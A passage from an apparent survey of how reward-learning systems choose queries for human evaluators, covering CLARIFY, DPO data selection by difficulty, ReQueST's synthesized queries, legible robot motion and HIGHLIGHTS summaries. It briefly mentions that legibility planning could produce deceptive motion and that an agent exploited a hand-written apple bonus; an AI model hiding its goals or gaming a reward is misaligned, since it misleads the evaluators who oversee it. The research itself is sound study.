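*CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu et al., 2025) lets evaluators skip pairs that are too similar to compare, and uses the skips to choose better questions. It places every clip on a learned map. Training pushes two clips apart if the evaluator could compare them and pulls them together if the evaluator skipped them. The algorithm then favors pairs separated by distances at which clear answers are common, and among these picks those with the most disagreement.

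CLARIFY learns from the pairs that evaluators skip, so they can show which questions are hard without the method assuming that reward differences determine difficulty. It could learn to avoid differences that people can't see, if people skip those pairs rather than guess. But in most of the experiments, a program skipped pairs whenever their rewards were close, so reward differences still determined which questions counted as hard, as the softmax model assumes.

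The main human test used a simulated walking robot, with three runs of 100 answers for each method. With CLARIFY, 87% of people's choices matched the true reward, compared with 67% for OPRL, which selects questions by disagreement. The robot trained with CLARIFY also walked better.

In a further experiment, an algorithm chose pairs solely for how likely they were to get a clear answer from the simulated evaluator. Success at turning a dial fell from 78% to 61%, and success at sweeping an object into a hole fell from 68% to 49%. The researchers think that the clearest pairs were too similar to one another, so the answers kept giving the reward model the same information.

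The results for OPRL suggest the same. On a hammering task, the simulated evaluator could answer only 13% of OPRL's questions, compared with 50% for a simpler baseline that didn't select by disagreement, but OPRL outperformed that baseline on all nine tasks. OPRL also combines several reward models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of question selection, but having more answerable questions wasn't enough to make the baseline better.

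### Difficult for the model or for the evaluator

Researchers who train language models face a similar choice when they decide which comparisons to train on, though these comparisons usually have labels already. Several studies recommend dropping difficult comparisons and others recommend keeping them, but they don't all mean the same thing by "difficult".

In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) measure how difficult a comparison is for the model. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons to make preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones, without a separate reward model. They trained models on half of a dataset and measured how badly the models predicted the preferences in the other half. A comparison counts as difficult if this prediction error is large.

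Dropping the most difficult half of the data improved results on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The win rate rose from 12.5% to 28.9% for Mistral 7B, a small open model, and from 15.5% to 25.3% for Llama 3 8B. Bigger models could handle more of the difficult data. The best share to keep rose from 64% to 81% as model size increased from 3 billion to 14 billion parameters. Frontier models are much larger, so there may be little reason to drop difficult data when training them.

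Gao and colleagues' results show little about what evaluators find difficult. The labels in their main dataset came from AI ratings. They also found hardly any relationship between how hard a comparison was for a model to learn from and how similar GPT-4's ratings of the two answers were. A comparison can be easy to judge but hard for a model to learn from, for example because it involves long arithmetic.

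Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, come closer to measuring how difficult a comparison is for the evaluator. They call a comparison difficult if the two answers have close ratings, although these ratings also came from language models. Training with DPO on close comparisons gave worse results than training on clear ones. But training the model to imitate only the preferred answer in the closest pairs gave better results on AlpacaEval 2, after a correction for answer length, than discarding those pairs. Results elsewhere were mixed. With Llama 3 8B, the full method did worse than ordinary DPO on Arena-Hard.

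Imitation trains the model on the preferred answer but depends very little on the evaluator's judgment. If both answers are good, it hardly matters which one the evaluator picked. But if one has a serious flaw that the evaluator missed, imitation can teach the model that flaw.

### Opposite policies

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, kept only the 10% of comparisons that were most difficult for a model, the kind that Gao and colleagues discarded. They ranked comparisons by how much more the model favored the preferred answer than the rejected one. Gao and colleagues' prediction error is a function of this same gap, so a given model would rank the comparisons the same way with either measure. Both teams report better results than with ordinary training on the full dataset, at least on AlpacaEval 2.

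Qi and colleagues justify their method partly by arguing that a comparison provides the most information when the model gives each answer a 50% chance. This criterion is H(answer) without the subtracted term, so it has the same flaw as volume removal. The ranking also starts with pairs where the model strongly favors the rejected answer, and some of those are probably labeling errors.

The two teams used different models to measure difficulty and kept very different amounts of data, which may explain some of the conflict. Longer answers may also explain some of it. When Pang and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' method on Llama 3 8B, the win rate rose from 16.8% to 30.4%, while the length-corrected rate fell slightly, from 9.4% to 8.9%. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method favors long answers, but they found a clear improvement even after correcting for length. The evidence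 doesn't support a general rule for either dropping or keeping comparisons that are difficult for models.

### When people find comparisons difficult

A few studies measured difficulty for human evaluators directly. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studied how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, ten people repeated their comparisons after three days. They picked the same side 74% of the time if they had first called one answer "much better", and 59% if they had called it "slightly better". With only 75 comparisons, this difference could be due to chance. The researchers then tested reward models only on "much better" pairs, so the results don't measure how the models handle pairs that people found close.

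In *PADMÉ* (2026), which tested AI judges of agents' work, AI filters tended to remove pairs on which people disagreed, but not pairs on which they felt unsure. Besides judging each pair, annotators recorded whether they were certain, leaning one way or guessing. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.55 on pairs where all three annotators were certain and 0.27 on the rest.

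There are good reasons to remove some of these pairs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduces a set of reward models, found that even trained annotators struggled with comparisons that were subjective or depended on missing context. Reward models trained on a mix of pairs with opposite preferences tended to learn irrelevant cues such as formatting.

*VA-Judger* (2026) describes a reward model for generated video with sound, whose developers decided that hard pairs were worth the extra work. In a trial of 200 pairs with similar overall quality, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people on only 60%, so the developers had people label all 9,146 hard pairs. Gemini also wrote explanations for training, but the developers kept only those that matched both the human choice and the reasons people had selected, which left 4,436 training examples. Many of the hard pairs probably dropped out at this stage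 because Gemini couldn't reproduce the human judgment.

### What was lost with the dropped comparisons

The clearest evidence of a loss comes from the appendices to Gao and colleagues' paper. They looked at individual examples from a smaller dataset, arranged by difficulty. Around the point where performance began to decline, the labels were correct, but the tasks included adding large numbers and translating Japanese into Filipino. Among the most difficult examples, some labels looked wrong. For instance, one task was to punctuate a short phrase about a ferry trip. The answer marked as preferred rambled about the scenery, while the rejected one just added the punctuation.

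To test whether wrong labels were the main problem, the team reversed the labels on the most difficult 40% of the data. Performance didn't recover, so they concluded that errors weren't the main cause. But reversing a whole group also makes every correct label wrong, so it would have helped only if most of the labels were wrong to begin with. Dropping the group removes its wrong labels along with its correct ones.

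Mistral 7B scored 30.4% on GSM8K, a grade-school math test, after ordinary DPO and 14.5% after training on only the easier half of the data. Keeping 60% of the data brought the score back to 28.6%. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop to the missing math examples, but they also found that the model often gave correct answers in a chatty style that the automatic grader didn't accept. The three other models they tested lost between 1 and 6 points. Mistral's AlpacaEval win rate more than doubled in the same experiment, so someone who looked only at the main results would have missed the drop in math.

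Qi and colleagues' results show why such losses should be compared with those from random selection. When they kept only the most difficult tenth of one dataset, the reward model's accuracy on reasoning questions fell from 83.5% to 61.4%. But a random tenth gave 63.4%, so most of the loss came from having less data. On another dataset, accuracy fell from 77.2% to 69.9% with the most difficult tenth but only to 75.6% with a random tenth, so the selection itself also reduced accuracy.

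None of these studies tested what a model fails to learn when researchers drop comparisons that human evaluators can't judge. A direct test would get reliable labels for those comparisons from experts or people with more time, then check whether a model trained without them gets them wrong. This would have been easy for S-EPOA and CLARIFY, because a formula gives the true reward of every clip. The researchers could have checked how their reward models scored the pairs that the algorithms avoided, but they reported the robots' overall performance instead.

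## Keeping invented behavior realistic enough to judge

Most of the methods described so far choose their queries from existing behavior. If none of that behavior shows a particular failure, no selection rule can show it to an evaluator. An algorithm that constructs its own queries can avoid this problem, but it may construct something that nobody can interpret, like Lang and Baum's blurred digits.

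*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization), which is meant to keep the benefits of invented queries while making them realistic enough to judge. The method learns a model of what can happen in an environment, then searches for the most useful behavior to show, with a penalty for behavior that is unlikely under the model.

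### How ReQueST constructs a query

ReQueST first trains a generative model on recordings of an agent acting at random, with no human involved. The model estimates how likely a starting state is and acts as a learned simulator of the environment by predicting which state will follow a given state and action. If the states are images, another network compresses each frame into a short list of numbers, and the search for queries runs over those numbers instead of pixels.

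The evaluator labels each moment of a query as good, neutral or unsafe, and each label has a fixed reward. In one task, the rewards are 1, 0 and −10. Four neural networks learn to predict the labels, and the predicted reward is the average of the three rewards, weighted by their predicted probabilities. If a state has a 90% chance of being good and a 10% chance of being unsafe, its predicted reward is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, slightly worse than a neutral state.

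Ideally, each query would be the one whose answer most improves the agent's performance once it is in use. Nobody can calculate that for a realistic task, so in each round ReQueST constructs one query for each of four simpler acquisition functions:

- Uncertainty is highest where the four networks disagree about the label.
- High predicted reward picks out the behavior that the reward model rates best. If the rating is wrong, this is a false positive, and the evaluator can correct it before an agent learns to exploit it.
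- Low predicted reward picks out the behavior that the model rates worst. Unsafe states are rare in ordinary recordings, so these queries give the model more examples of them.
- Novelty is highest for behavior that is far from everything the evaluator has already labeled.

The networks then train on the new labels, and the process repeats until the user is satisfied with the reward model's predictions. An agent acts in the real environment only after this. It uses the simulator to try out sequences of actions and follows the one with the highest predicted reward.

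### The realism penalty

Each query is the trajectory τ that maximizes

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

J is one of the four acquisition functions, and p(τ) is the likelihood of the trajectory under the generative model. The number λ ≥ 0 sets how much usefulness the algorithm gives up for realism.

Suppose trajectory A has J = 5 and log p = −40, while trajectory B has J = 3 and log p = −10. B is less useful but about ten trillion times as likely. With λ = 0, A scores 5 and B scores 3, so the evaluator sees A. With λ = 0.1, A scores 5 − 4 = 1 and B scores 3 − 1 = 2, so the evaluator sees B. The choice switches from A to B at about λ = 0.067.

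At λ = 0 there is no penalty, so a car can be on the road in one frame and in a field in the next. Even then, each frame tends to look somewhat like a real one, because the network that turns the compressed numbers back into images learned from real frames.

Reddy and colleagues use λ = ∞ for a different procedure, in which the algorithm chooses only a starting state and a sequence of actions, and the simulator computes the rest of the trajectory. The query still maximizes J, but only among trajectories that the simulator can produce.

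This realism constraint allows behavior that isn't sensible, because the formula for p(τ) includes the probability of each state given the previous state and action, but not the probability of the action itself. A car that teleports onto the grass gets a large penalty, while a car that steers straight onto the grass gets little or none, as long as the simulator predicts that the steering leads there. At λ = ∞, the low-reward query in a racing game showed the car leaving the road as fast as it could, which is possible but not predictable.

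### A trap that ordinary behavior never reveals

The clearest demonstration of ReQueST uses a point that moves around a square. The point has to reach a goal region toward the lower left and avoid a trap toward the upper right. In training, it starts in the lower left corner, close to the goal. In the test, it starts in the upper right corner, with the trap between it and the goal.

Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with two methods that show evaluators only what an agent actually does in the training environment. In one, the agent tries to maximize the current predicted reward, much as in Christiano and colleagues' system. In the other, it moves at random. Neither agent is likely to reach the trap from its starting corner. The reward models from both methods failed to detect any unsafe states, and the resulting agents crashed into the trap in 75% of test runs and never reached the goal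 in the rest.

ReQueST can generate queries about the trap without moving an agent there, because each query here is a single step from the starting corner to any point on the map. The reward model begins with a few demonstrations in which the good states lie up and to the right of the neutral ones, so it wrongly predicts that states even farther in that direction are better. The first high-reward queries therefore land in the far upper right corner, where the evaluator labels them neutral. After a few more rounds, the low-reward queries cluster inside the trap and the uncertain ones around the edges of the trap and the goal. The final reward model detected every unsafe state in the evaluation data, and the agent never crashed.

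These queries are physically impossible. The agent can move at most 0.01 of the square's width per step, so it needs more than 140 steps to cross from corner to corner, but a query crosses in one. They are still easy to judge because the label depends only on where the point ends up. At λ = ∞, a one-step query could show only points within 0.01 of the starting corner, so the evaluator would never learn that the rest of the square contained anything to ask about.

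Most of the advantage in this task came from being able to show distant points at all. A reward model trained on positions drawn at random across the whole map also worked, though it learned more slowly than ReQueST, so the four acquisition functions mainly reduced the number of queries needed.

### How much realism worked best

Reddy and colleagues varied λ on three tasks: navigation, handwritten digits, and Car Racing, a top-down video game in which the car has to cover new stretches of road without driving onto the grass.

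| Task | Difference between training and test | Best λ |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Training images show 5 to 9, test images show 0 to 4 | Intermediate |
| Navigation | Opposite starting corners | 0 |
| Car Racing | None | ∞ |

The navigation result was a check that the method worked as intended. Reddy and colleagues tested only 0 and ∞, on a task they had designed so that 0 should succeed and ∞ should fail.

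The design of the digit task also helped. The generative model learned from images of all ten digits, so a 3 counted as realistic even though the training environment contained no 3s. If the model had learned only from the digits 5 to 9, the penalty would probably have pushed queries away from the digits the test required.

In Car Racing, constructing the frames freely produced incomprehensible queries, even with a high λ. Each query is 50 frames long, so there are many frames that can go wrong. Reddy and colleagues had to start each query from a real frame and generate every later frame from the simulator's predictions. With λ = 0, the car in the novelty query drives toward the white void beyond the edge of the map. With λ = ∞, the car stays still, which is novel because the recordings mostly show it moving.

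No people took part in the experiments by Reddy and colleagues. Programs with access to the correct answers labeled the queries. Reddy and colleagues mention people's difficulty judging unrealistic queries as a reason to keep queries realistic, but it can't explain why Car Racing needed realistic ones in these experiments. For digits, the evaluator was a classifier trained on all the labeled data, which assigns a digit to any image, even one that a person would refuse to label. The sweep therefore measured which queries are most useful when the evaluator never gets confused. If people make more mistakes on unrealistic images, the best λ for digits would probably be higher with human evaluators. In navigation it might not change, since anyone can see whether a dot is inside a circle.

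The tasks also differ in too many ways to tell why the best λ varied. Car Racing is the only one without distribution shift (a difference between the situations in training and those in use), but it is also the only one with long sequences of images. Either could be why λ = ∞ worked best there.

Distribution shift seems to explain much of ReQueST's advantage on the digit and navigation tasks. When Reddy and colleagues tested those systems in their training environments instead, ReQueST did about as well as the simpler methods or worse. Real behavior from the training environment was then the right thing to label. In Car Racing, however, ReQueST outperformed the simpler methods without any shift. Reddy and colleagues attribute this to the simpler methods' queries, which were repetitive and rarely showed the car off the road. Removing the low-reward queries from ReQueST hurt its performance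 in Car Racing more than removing any other type.

Reddy and colleagues also suggest that people could use the queries to decide when to stop. If the user finds the uncertain queries easy, the reward model still has something to learn, but once they are "genuinely ambiguous", the user can stop. However, hard cases can feel ambiguous too, so a user who can't tell whether a blurry car is on the road might stop when a clearer view would have helped.

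### What staying close to real examples can cost

A simpler way to keep queries realistic is to take a real example and change only a small part of it. *Learning using Local Membership Queries* (2012) studies this idea mathematically, with the aim of asking questions that make sense to human labelers. A local query may differ from a real example in at most a fixed number of features. If the limit is one and each email is described by the words it contains, the learner can take a real email and ask whether it would still be spam without the word "free".

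Bary's (2015) master's thesis, also titled *Learning Using Local Membership Queries*, shows that changing even one feature can make a learner more powerful than one that only receives labeled examples. Bary says only that the changed examples will "hopefully" look natural to people.

The constraint can also remove most of the benefit of inventing queries. *Distribution Free Learning with Local Queries* (2016) considers automata, simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time and then accept or reject it. A learner that can ask about any string can efficiently work out how such a machine behaves, but one limited to altered versions of its examples probably can't, even if it may change up to n^0.99 of a string's n symbols (about 933 of 1,000).

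This worst-case result makes no assumption about where the examples come from. Under more favorable assumptions, small changes are enough for some kinds of rules. Automata are still a useful warning, because the learner loses its advantage even under an extremely loose limit. The queries it needs may have little in common with any example it has seen.

### People judging a learned simulator

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested ReQueST with real people. The agent has to collect three apples in a first-person 3D arena. One apple is behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. In one version of the task, the arena has no walls, so the agent can fall off the edge.

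Twenty contractors first spent 160 person-hours exploring the arena, with instructions to go everywhere, look at everything and avoid falling. The simulator was trained on about 15,000 of their recordings. Giving feedback took only ten person-hours. In the first round, a contractor judged 500 simulated clips of random actions. In the second, a contractor judged 200 clips the algorithm had optimized for very high or very low predicted reward. For each clip, the contractor drew a curve showing how well the agent was doing at each moment.

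The trained agent collected two of the three apples on average. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent collected all three, but even in the best case it fell off the edge more than 900 times before it learned not to. ReQueST reduced falls during training by a factor of 3 to 20, and the remaining falls were all mistakes by the contractors while exploring. This is good evidence that people's judgments of simulated clips can train a fairly competent and much safer agent. However, Rahtz and colleagues had to supplement the feedback with a hand-written bonus for eating apples, which the agent sometimes triggered by walking up to an apple and then turning sharply away.

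Realistic clips of random behavior often weren't informative. Only about 10 of the 500 clips in the first round showed the agent eating an apple. When contractors used labels like those in the original ReQueST instead of drawing curves, the agent could barely collect one apple consistently. Curves worked better because contractors could also use them to give the agent credit for getting closer to an apple.

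The simulator produced every clip by starting from a real frame and computing the rest from a sequence of actions. This corresponds to λ = ∞. The study didn't compare these clips with less constrained queries, so it can't show whether a strict realism constraint helped people judge or hid anything from them.

Rahtz and colleagues' experiments show that the constraint is only as good as the simulator. Apples flickered in and out of existence, and long clips sometimes turned into a jumble of colors. In another version of the task, red blocks served as hazards, and the simulator put them in arbitrary places if they were missing from the first frame. Contractors already found it hard to judge the distance to an apple consistently, and the researchers think the poor image quality made this worse.

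Contractors had instructions to draw a zero when a clip was too blurry to follow. Zero was also the correct value for a clear view of a blank wall, so the reward model received the same number for both. The lowest value, −10, was for getting too close to the edge, so a blurry clip of an agent about to fall would score higher than a clear one. Christiano and colleagues discarded such clips, which at least avoids labeling them as harmless.

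Exploration also determined what the evaluators could see, because a simulator trained on the contractors' recordings has little basis for showing a hazard that none of them ever approached. However, when Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording that contained a fall, retrained the simulator and collected new feedback, the final agent was about as safe as before. It could still learn from clips that showed it close to the edge, which contractors also marked as bad.

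Some dangers come with no such warning. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where a safe situation can become unsafe almost instantly. They suggest training the simulator on dropped plastic cups and hoping it generalizes. Someone still has to think of the danger in advance, which is easier for a cup than for a hazard nobody knows about.

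### Impossible behavior that gets high ratings

In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023) also show people simulated trajectories, but they reduce the evaluator's work by asking for a choice between two trajectories instead of a label for every moment. They take the trajectories from those the robot's planner has already simulated while looking for good actions, and use information gain to choose which pairs to show. The planner's final candidates are often nearly identical, so they also include earlier, worse ones to give people a clearer choice.

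Choosing between whole trajectories creates a risk that ReQueST's impossible steps in the navigation task avoided. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives the example of a simulated maze in which one path reaches the goal in seven steps and another reaches it in three by passing through a wall, which a flaw in the simulator allows. A person asked which path does the task better may well choose the shorter one. The agent then plans to use the shortcut and walks into the wall in the real maze.

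People will judge the impossible path quickly and probably agree, but their answers are wrong because the path can't happen. A realism constraint based on the simulator doesn't help, because the shortcut is normal in the simulator. Better simulators reduce the problem but haven't removed it. Bhamidipaty and colleagues point out that even large generative models produce scenes in which objects pass through solid surfaces or vanish between frames.

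To solve this, they instead ask evaluators which of two simulated paths is more physically realistic, and use the answers to correct the simulator. Almost anyone can see that walking through a wall is wrong, so evaluators now look for the flaw that would have misled them. With 1,600 answers, focused on situations where several versions of the simulator disagreed, the share of correct predictions in a 10-by-10 maze rose from 87.6% to 97.2%. The same number of answers about randomly chosen situations raised it to 93.2%.

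A program gave those answers too, by comparing each path with the true rules of the maze. The assumption that people would spot the errors is plausible for paths that go through walls, but less so for subtler mistakes, such as a car that brakes a little too well. Bhamidipaty and colleagues aim only at obvious violations. Asking about realism is also an inefficient way to build a simulator from nothing. On their test tasks, about a million answers produced errors comparable to those from 1,000 ordinary recorded steps.

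### Realism and human evaluators

As of late 2026, no published study appears to vary how realistic the shown behavior is and measure how well real people judge it. Car Racing would be a natural place to start. Researchers could construct queries at several values of λ, have people label them, and count how many labels match the game's rules. The closest evidence comes from images and sentences.

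Huijser and van Gemert (2017), in *Active Decision Boundary Annotation with Deep Generative Models*, used a generative model to produce rows of images that gradually change from one category to another. People marked the point where the category changed. This resembles Lang and Baum's search between two digits, but the in-between images come from a model trained on real images, so they are less likely to be meaningless blurs.

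Ten people each marked the same ten rows for three pairs of categories. For zeros and eights in photographs of house numbers, they saw a change in all but one row, and their marks differed from the average by about one image. For shoes and handbags, where the model worked worst, they saw no change in five of the ten rows, and their marks differed from the average by about nine images. In simulations, errors of four or five images canceled the method's advantage over ordinary labeling. Poor image quality probably explains much of the difference between the two pairs, but shoes and handbags also vary more than digits do, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of realism.

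*Active Learning via Membership Query Synthesis for Semi-supervised Sentence Classification* (Schumann and Rehbein, 2019) came closer to a direct test. The algorithm chose a point near the boundary between positive and negative film reviews. It then either generated a new sentence from that point or looked up the nearest real sentence in a collection of 1.2 million. An annotator labeled each sentence positive or negative, or skipped it, without knowing where it came from.

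| Sentences shown | Skipped | Median time | Median length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 28% | 1.4 seconds | 4 words |
| Nearest real sentence | 34% | 4.1 seconds | 9 words |
| Random real sentence | 37% | 4.1 seconds | 9 words |

For the same number of labels, the real sentences closest to the chosen points produced a better classifier than the generated sentences. But the generated sentences were easier to label, and they produced a better classifier for the same amount of annotation time.

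These figures come from a single annotator, who was one of the researchers, and there were no correct labels to check the answers against. The generated sentences were less than half as long as the real ones, and typical examples were "the acting is excellent" and "a complete mess". Real sentences from film reviews are often neutral or make little sense out of context, so the annotator may have found the generated ones easier simply because they were short and blunt.

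## Legible motion and selected highlights

A robot arm that reaches straight for one of two cups placed close together looks natural, but its goal stays unclear for most of the motion. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) argued that expected motion and clear motion are "fundamentally different and often contradictory", though roboticists had often assumed that a robot makes its intentions clear by moving as people expect. If they are right, a rule that keeps only natural-looking queries could discard behavior that evaluators find easier to understand.

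### From goal to action and from action to goal

*Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) gives the fullest account of the theory. Predictable motion matches the action an observer expects when they know the goal. For example, people who know that someone wants coffee expect them to pour beans into the grinder. Legible motion lets an observer infer the goal quickly and correctly from the action, as people do when they see someone pouring beans into a grinder and conclude that they want coffee.

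Both properties depend on a cost C, which stands for whatever the observer expects the robot to keep low. The predictability score is

Predictability = exp(−C)

Suppose the cost is the length of the path, and each cup is 10.1 units from the hand. A straight reach for the left cup has a cost of 10.1. A reach that first swings out to the left might have a cost of 12.0, which makes its score about a seventh as high.

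Legibility depends on what the observer believes partway through the motion. Let V be the lowest cost of reaching a goal from a given position. Then

P(goal | motion so far) ∝ P(goal) × exp(V from the start − V from the current position)

The cost of the motion so far is the same for every goal, so it cancels out, leaving only how much closer the hand has come to each goal. If both cups were equally likely at first, the odds depend only on how much more progress the hand has made toward one than the other, much as the softmax formula depends only on the difference between two rewards.

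Halfway through the straight reach, the hand is 5.1 units from the left cup and 5.5 from the right one. The gap of 0.4 gives the left cup a probability of 60%. Halfway through the wide reach, the distances are 5.6 and 7.4, and the gap of 1.8 gives the left cup a probability of 86%. The wide reach puts the hand 0.5 units farther from its target, the left cup, than the straight reach does, but 1.9 units farther from the right cup.

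The legibility score is the average probability of the true goal over the whole motion, with early moments counting more:

Legibility = ∫ P(true goal | motion up to t) (T − t) dt / ∫ (T − t) dt

T is the duration of the motion, so the weight T − t falls steadily to zero at the end. Four moments are enough for a rough calculation:

| Share of the path completed | Weight | Left cup's probability, straight reach | Left cup's probability, wide reach |
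|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| A quarter | 3 | 54% | 68% |
| Half | 2 | 60% | 86% |
| Three quarters | 1 | 75% | 89% |
| Weighted average | | 56% | 67% |

Dragan and Srinivasa's algorithm plans a legible motion by starting with the most predictable path and repeatedly adjusting it to raise the legibility score. The closer together the objects are, the more exaggerated the path has to be. If the target is the middle of three objects, the straight path is also the most legible, because swinging to either side would suggest a different target. If an obstacle is nearby, the legible path can pass closer to it than people would expect. Making a motion's goal clearer can therefore make the motion worse in a way that an evaluator might care about.

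Dragan and Srinivasa tested the theory with 432 people, who watched a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a person reach for one of two objects. Some viewers stopped the video once they thought they knew the goal. They scored higher the earlier they answered, and zero if they were wrong. Scores averaged 6.75 for the wide reaches and 5.73 for the direct ones, compared with 2.5 for random guessing. The difference between wide and direct reaches was statistically significant but small.

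Other viewers drew the path they expected, then rated how well the video matched it. For the dot, the direct path matched better, as the theory predicts. The researchers also count the result for the person as support, but it is doubtful because the reported p-value is 0.28. For HERB, the wide reach matched expectations at least as well as the direct one. When the researchers asked five more people what they expected HERB to do, each gave a different answer. One thought the hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, another expected the robot to move one joint at a time, and a third expected it to grasp the bottle from above. People may not agree on what natural motion looks like for an unfamiliar machine, which would make it hard to write a rule that filters for it.

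### How much strangeness helps

When there are only two goals, moving away from the wrong one always raises the legibility score, so the algorithm can keep widening the path without limit. The formula assumes that observers consider only the listed goals, however strange the motion becomes, but a real observer might decide that the robot is broken.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, therefore set an upper limit on the cost, C ≤ β, which they call a trust region. β plays a similar role to the penalty λ in ReQueST, but it limits departures from what people expect, while λ penalizes departures from what is likely under the simulator.

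To find out how large the limit should be, they showed people a 28-second video of a dot moving toward one of two goals. They tested seven limits: 10, 20, 40, 80, 160, 320, and a minimum, labeled 0, that allows only the most predictable path. Each person saw one video and stopped it as soon as they felt sure of the goal. Of 320 participants, 297 gave usable responses.

Every limit of 20 or more produced significantly better scores than the predictable path. The average score peaked at a limit of 40 and then leveled off. Dragan and Srinivasa had expected it to fall at high limits. The individual scores at 320 showed that people tended to answer almost immediately or wait until the dot had nearly arrived, so their scores contained little information about the middle of the motion. This may be why the average didn't fall.

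In a follow-up, 90 people watched the first half of the motion with a limit of 0, 40 or 320, then guessed the goal and rated their confidence. Confidence and accuracy were both highest at 40. Confidence differed significantly between 40 and 320. (The printed p-value of 0.45 is presumably a misprint, because the test statistic next to it corresponds to about 0.02.) People who saw the most exaggerated path were much more likely to believe that the dot was heading for neither goal.

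"Legible and natural-looking" is therefore two constraints, and enforcing one too strictly can work against the other. A filter that accepted only the most predictable motion would have removed the paths that people read best, while a planner with no limit would have confused people. Some unnaturalness helps an observer if it points toward the goal. But the best limit of 40 applies to one dot in one scene, and participants only had to identify a goal, which is easier than judging whether the behavior was good.

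### What a legible motion doesn't show

The planner starts with a known goal and searches for a motion that reveals it. This can help an evaluator mark down a reach early if it is clearly heading for the wrong cup. But the evaluator has to judge more than the goal, because a reach that is clearly for the right cup may still knock it to the floor.

Dragan and Srinivasa mention that their method could also produce deceptive motion, which hides the goal. Even honest communication can leave things out. *The Mirror Agent Model* (2026) describes an agent that uses a model of its observer to decide which parts of a scene to point out. In a simple tunnel environment, it pointed out the obstacles and the regions where it would be rewarded. It left out regions of other colors, because mentioning them would have suggested that it was following a different policy. These early results are only qualitative,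 but they show why an explanation that makes the goal clear can be a poor guide to the rest of the scene.

Legibility also depends on where the observer stands. The usual planner assumes an observer who sees the robot's exact position at all times. *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization* (Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa, 2016) gives the example of a robot that swings right to show that it is reaching for the bottle on the right. The swing is clear from the front but barely visible from the side. From there, the farther bottle appears higher up, so an upward swing is clearer.

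Nikolaidis and colleagues changed the planner to score motion as it appears from the observer's viewpoint. In a test with a simulated robot arm and 278 usable responses, people identified the goal 44% of the time, compared with 20% for motion planned for an all-seeing observer. If people were choosing between two bottles, as in the paper's illustrations, even 44% is below the 50% expected from guessing. From some viewpoints, arm movement alone may not be enough to show the goal, and a motion designed to be clear can mislead people who see it from the wrong side.

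Part of the motion may also be hidden from the observer. Nikolaidis and colleagues' planner exaggerates the robot's motion only where the observer can see it and otherwise takes a more direct path, since hidden motion can't make the goal clearer. This is harmless when a robot is reaching for an object, but partial views cause more serious problems when RLHF rewards a system for how its behavior looks.

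Even a motion that is legible from every angle shows an agent's behavior in only one situation. Watching a robot arm reach for a cup on an empty table doesn't show people what it will do if a child's hand is in the way. To judge an agent as a whole, people need to see it in many situations, but they don't have time to watch every one.

### Choosing the moments that matter most

A self-driving car might spend an hour in traffic before it has to make an important decision. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, introduced an algorithm that skips the traffic and shows the decision. It ranks each state, or moment, by

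Importance = value of the best action − value of the worst action

An action's value is the agent's estimate of the total future reward if it takes that action. Suppose a car can take this turn or the next one, and the values are 8.0 and 7.5. The importance is the difference, 0.5. If taking a highway exit has a value of 8 and missing it has a value of 2, the importance is 6, so the exit is more likely to appear in the summary.

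Amir and Amir applied the algorithm to agents that play Mrs. Pacman. It ran 50 simulated games for each agent and kept five 40-step clips around the most important states. Most of each clip showed what led up to the important state. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV avoids repetition by comparing each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and keeping whichever is more important.

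In the first study, 40 people saw summaries of two agents and picked the one they wanted to play on their behalf. The agents came from a set of three that had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, with longer training producing better play. The odds of picking the better agent were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the first five clips of play, and 2.4 times as high as with five random clips. The first five clips misled people who compared the weakest agent with the strongest, perhaps because the strongest took more risks early in the game.

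A second study with 48 people confirmed the advantage over random clips. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV did better than the original algorithm on the hardest comparison, between the agents with 200 and 400 games of training. Participants often mentioned that its summary of the weaker agent showed Pacman being eaten.

People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In one comparison in the first study, HIGHLIGHTS made people more accurate than random clips did, but no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers may feel they have seen enough because they don't know what the summary left out.

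Later studies also found that the explanations people like aren't necessarily the ones that improve their judgment. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) compared HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos with summaries that a language model wrote from logs of the agent's behavior. About three quarters of the 192 participants thought the written summaries were better for understanding the agent. But people who read them were not significantly better at matching a summary to the right agent. For an agent that could see only nearby squares, readers were significantly more confident than viewers but not significantly more accurate.

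Identifying an agent's goal is hard even when people have an explanation. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), 100 participants tried to identify agents' goals from four kinds of explanation. With the best kind, 44 people identified three or four goals, compared with fewer than ten for each of the others.

### Critical states

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, start from a similar idea. In most states, it hardly matters what a robot does, so people can learn more by watching the few states where it does matter. Huang and colleagues call a state critical if

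value of the best action − average value of all actions > t

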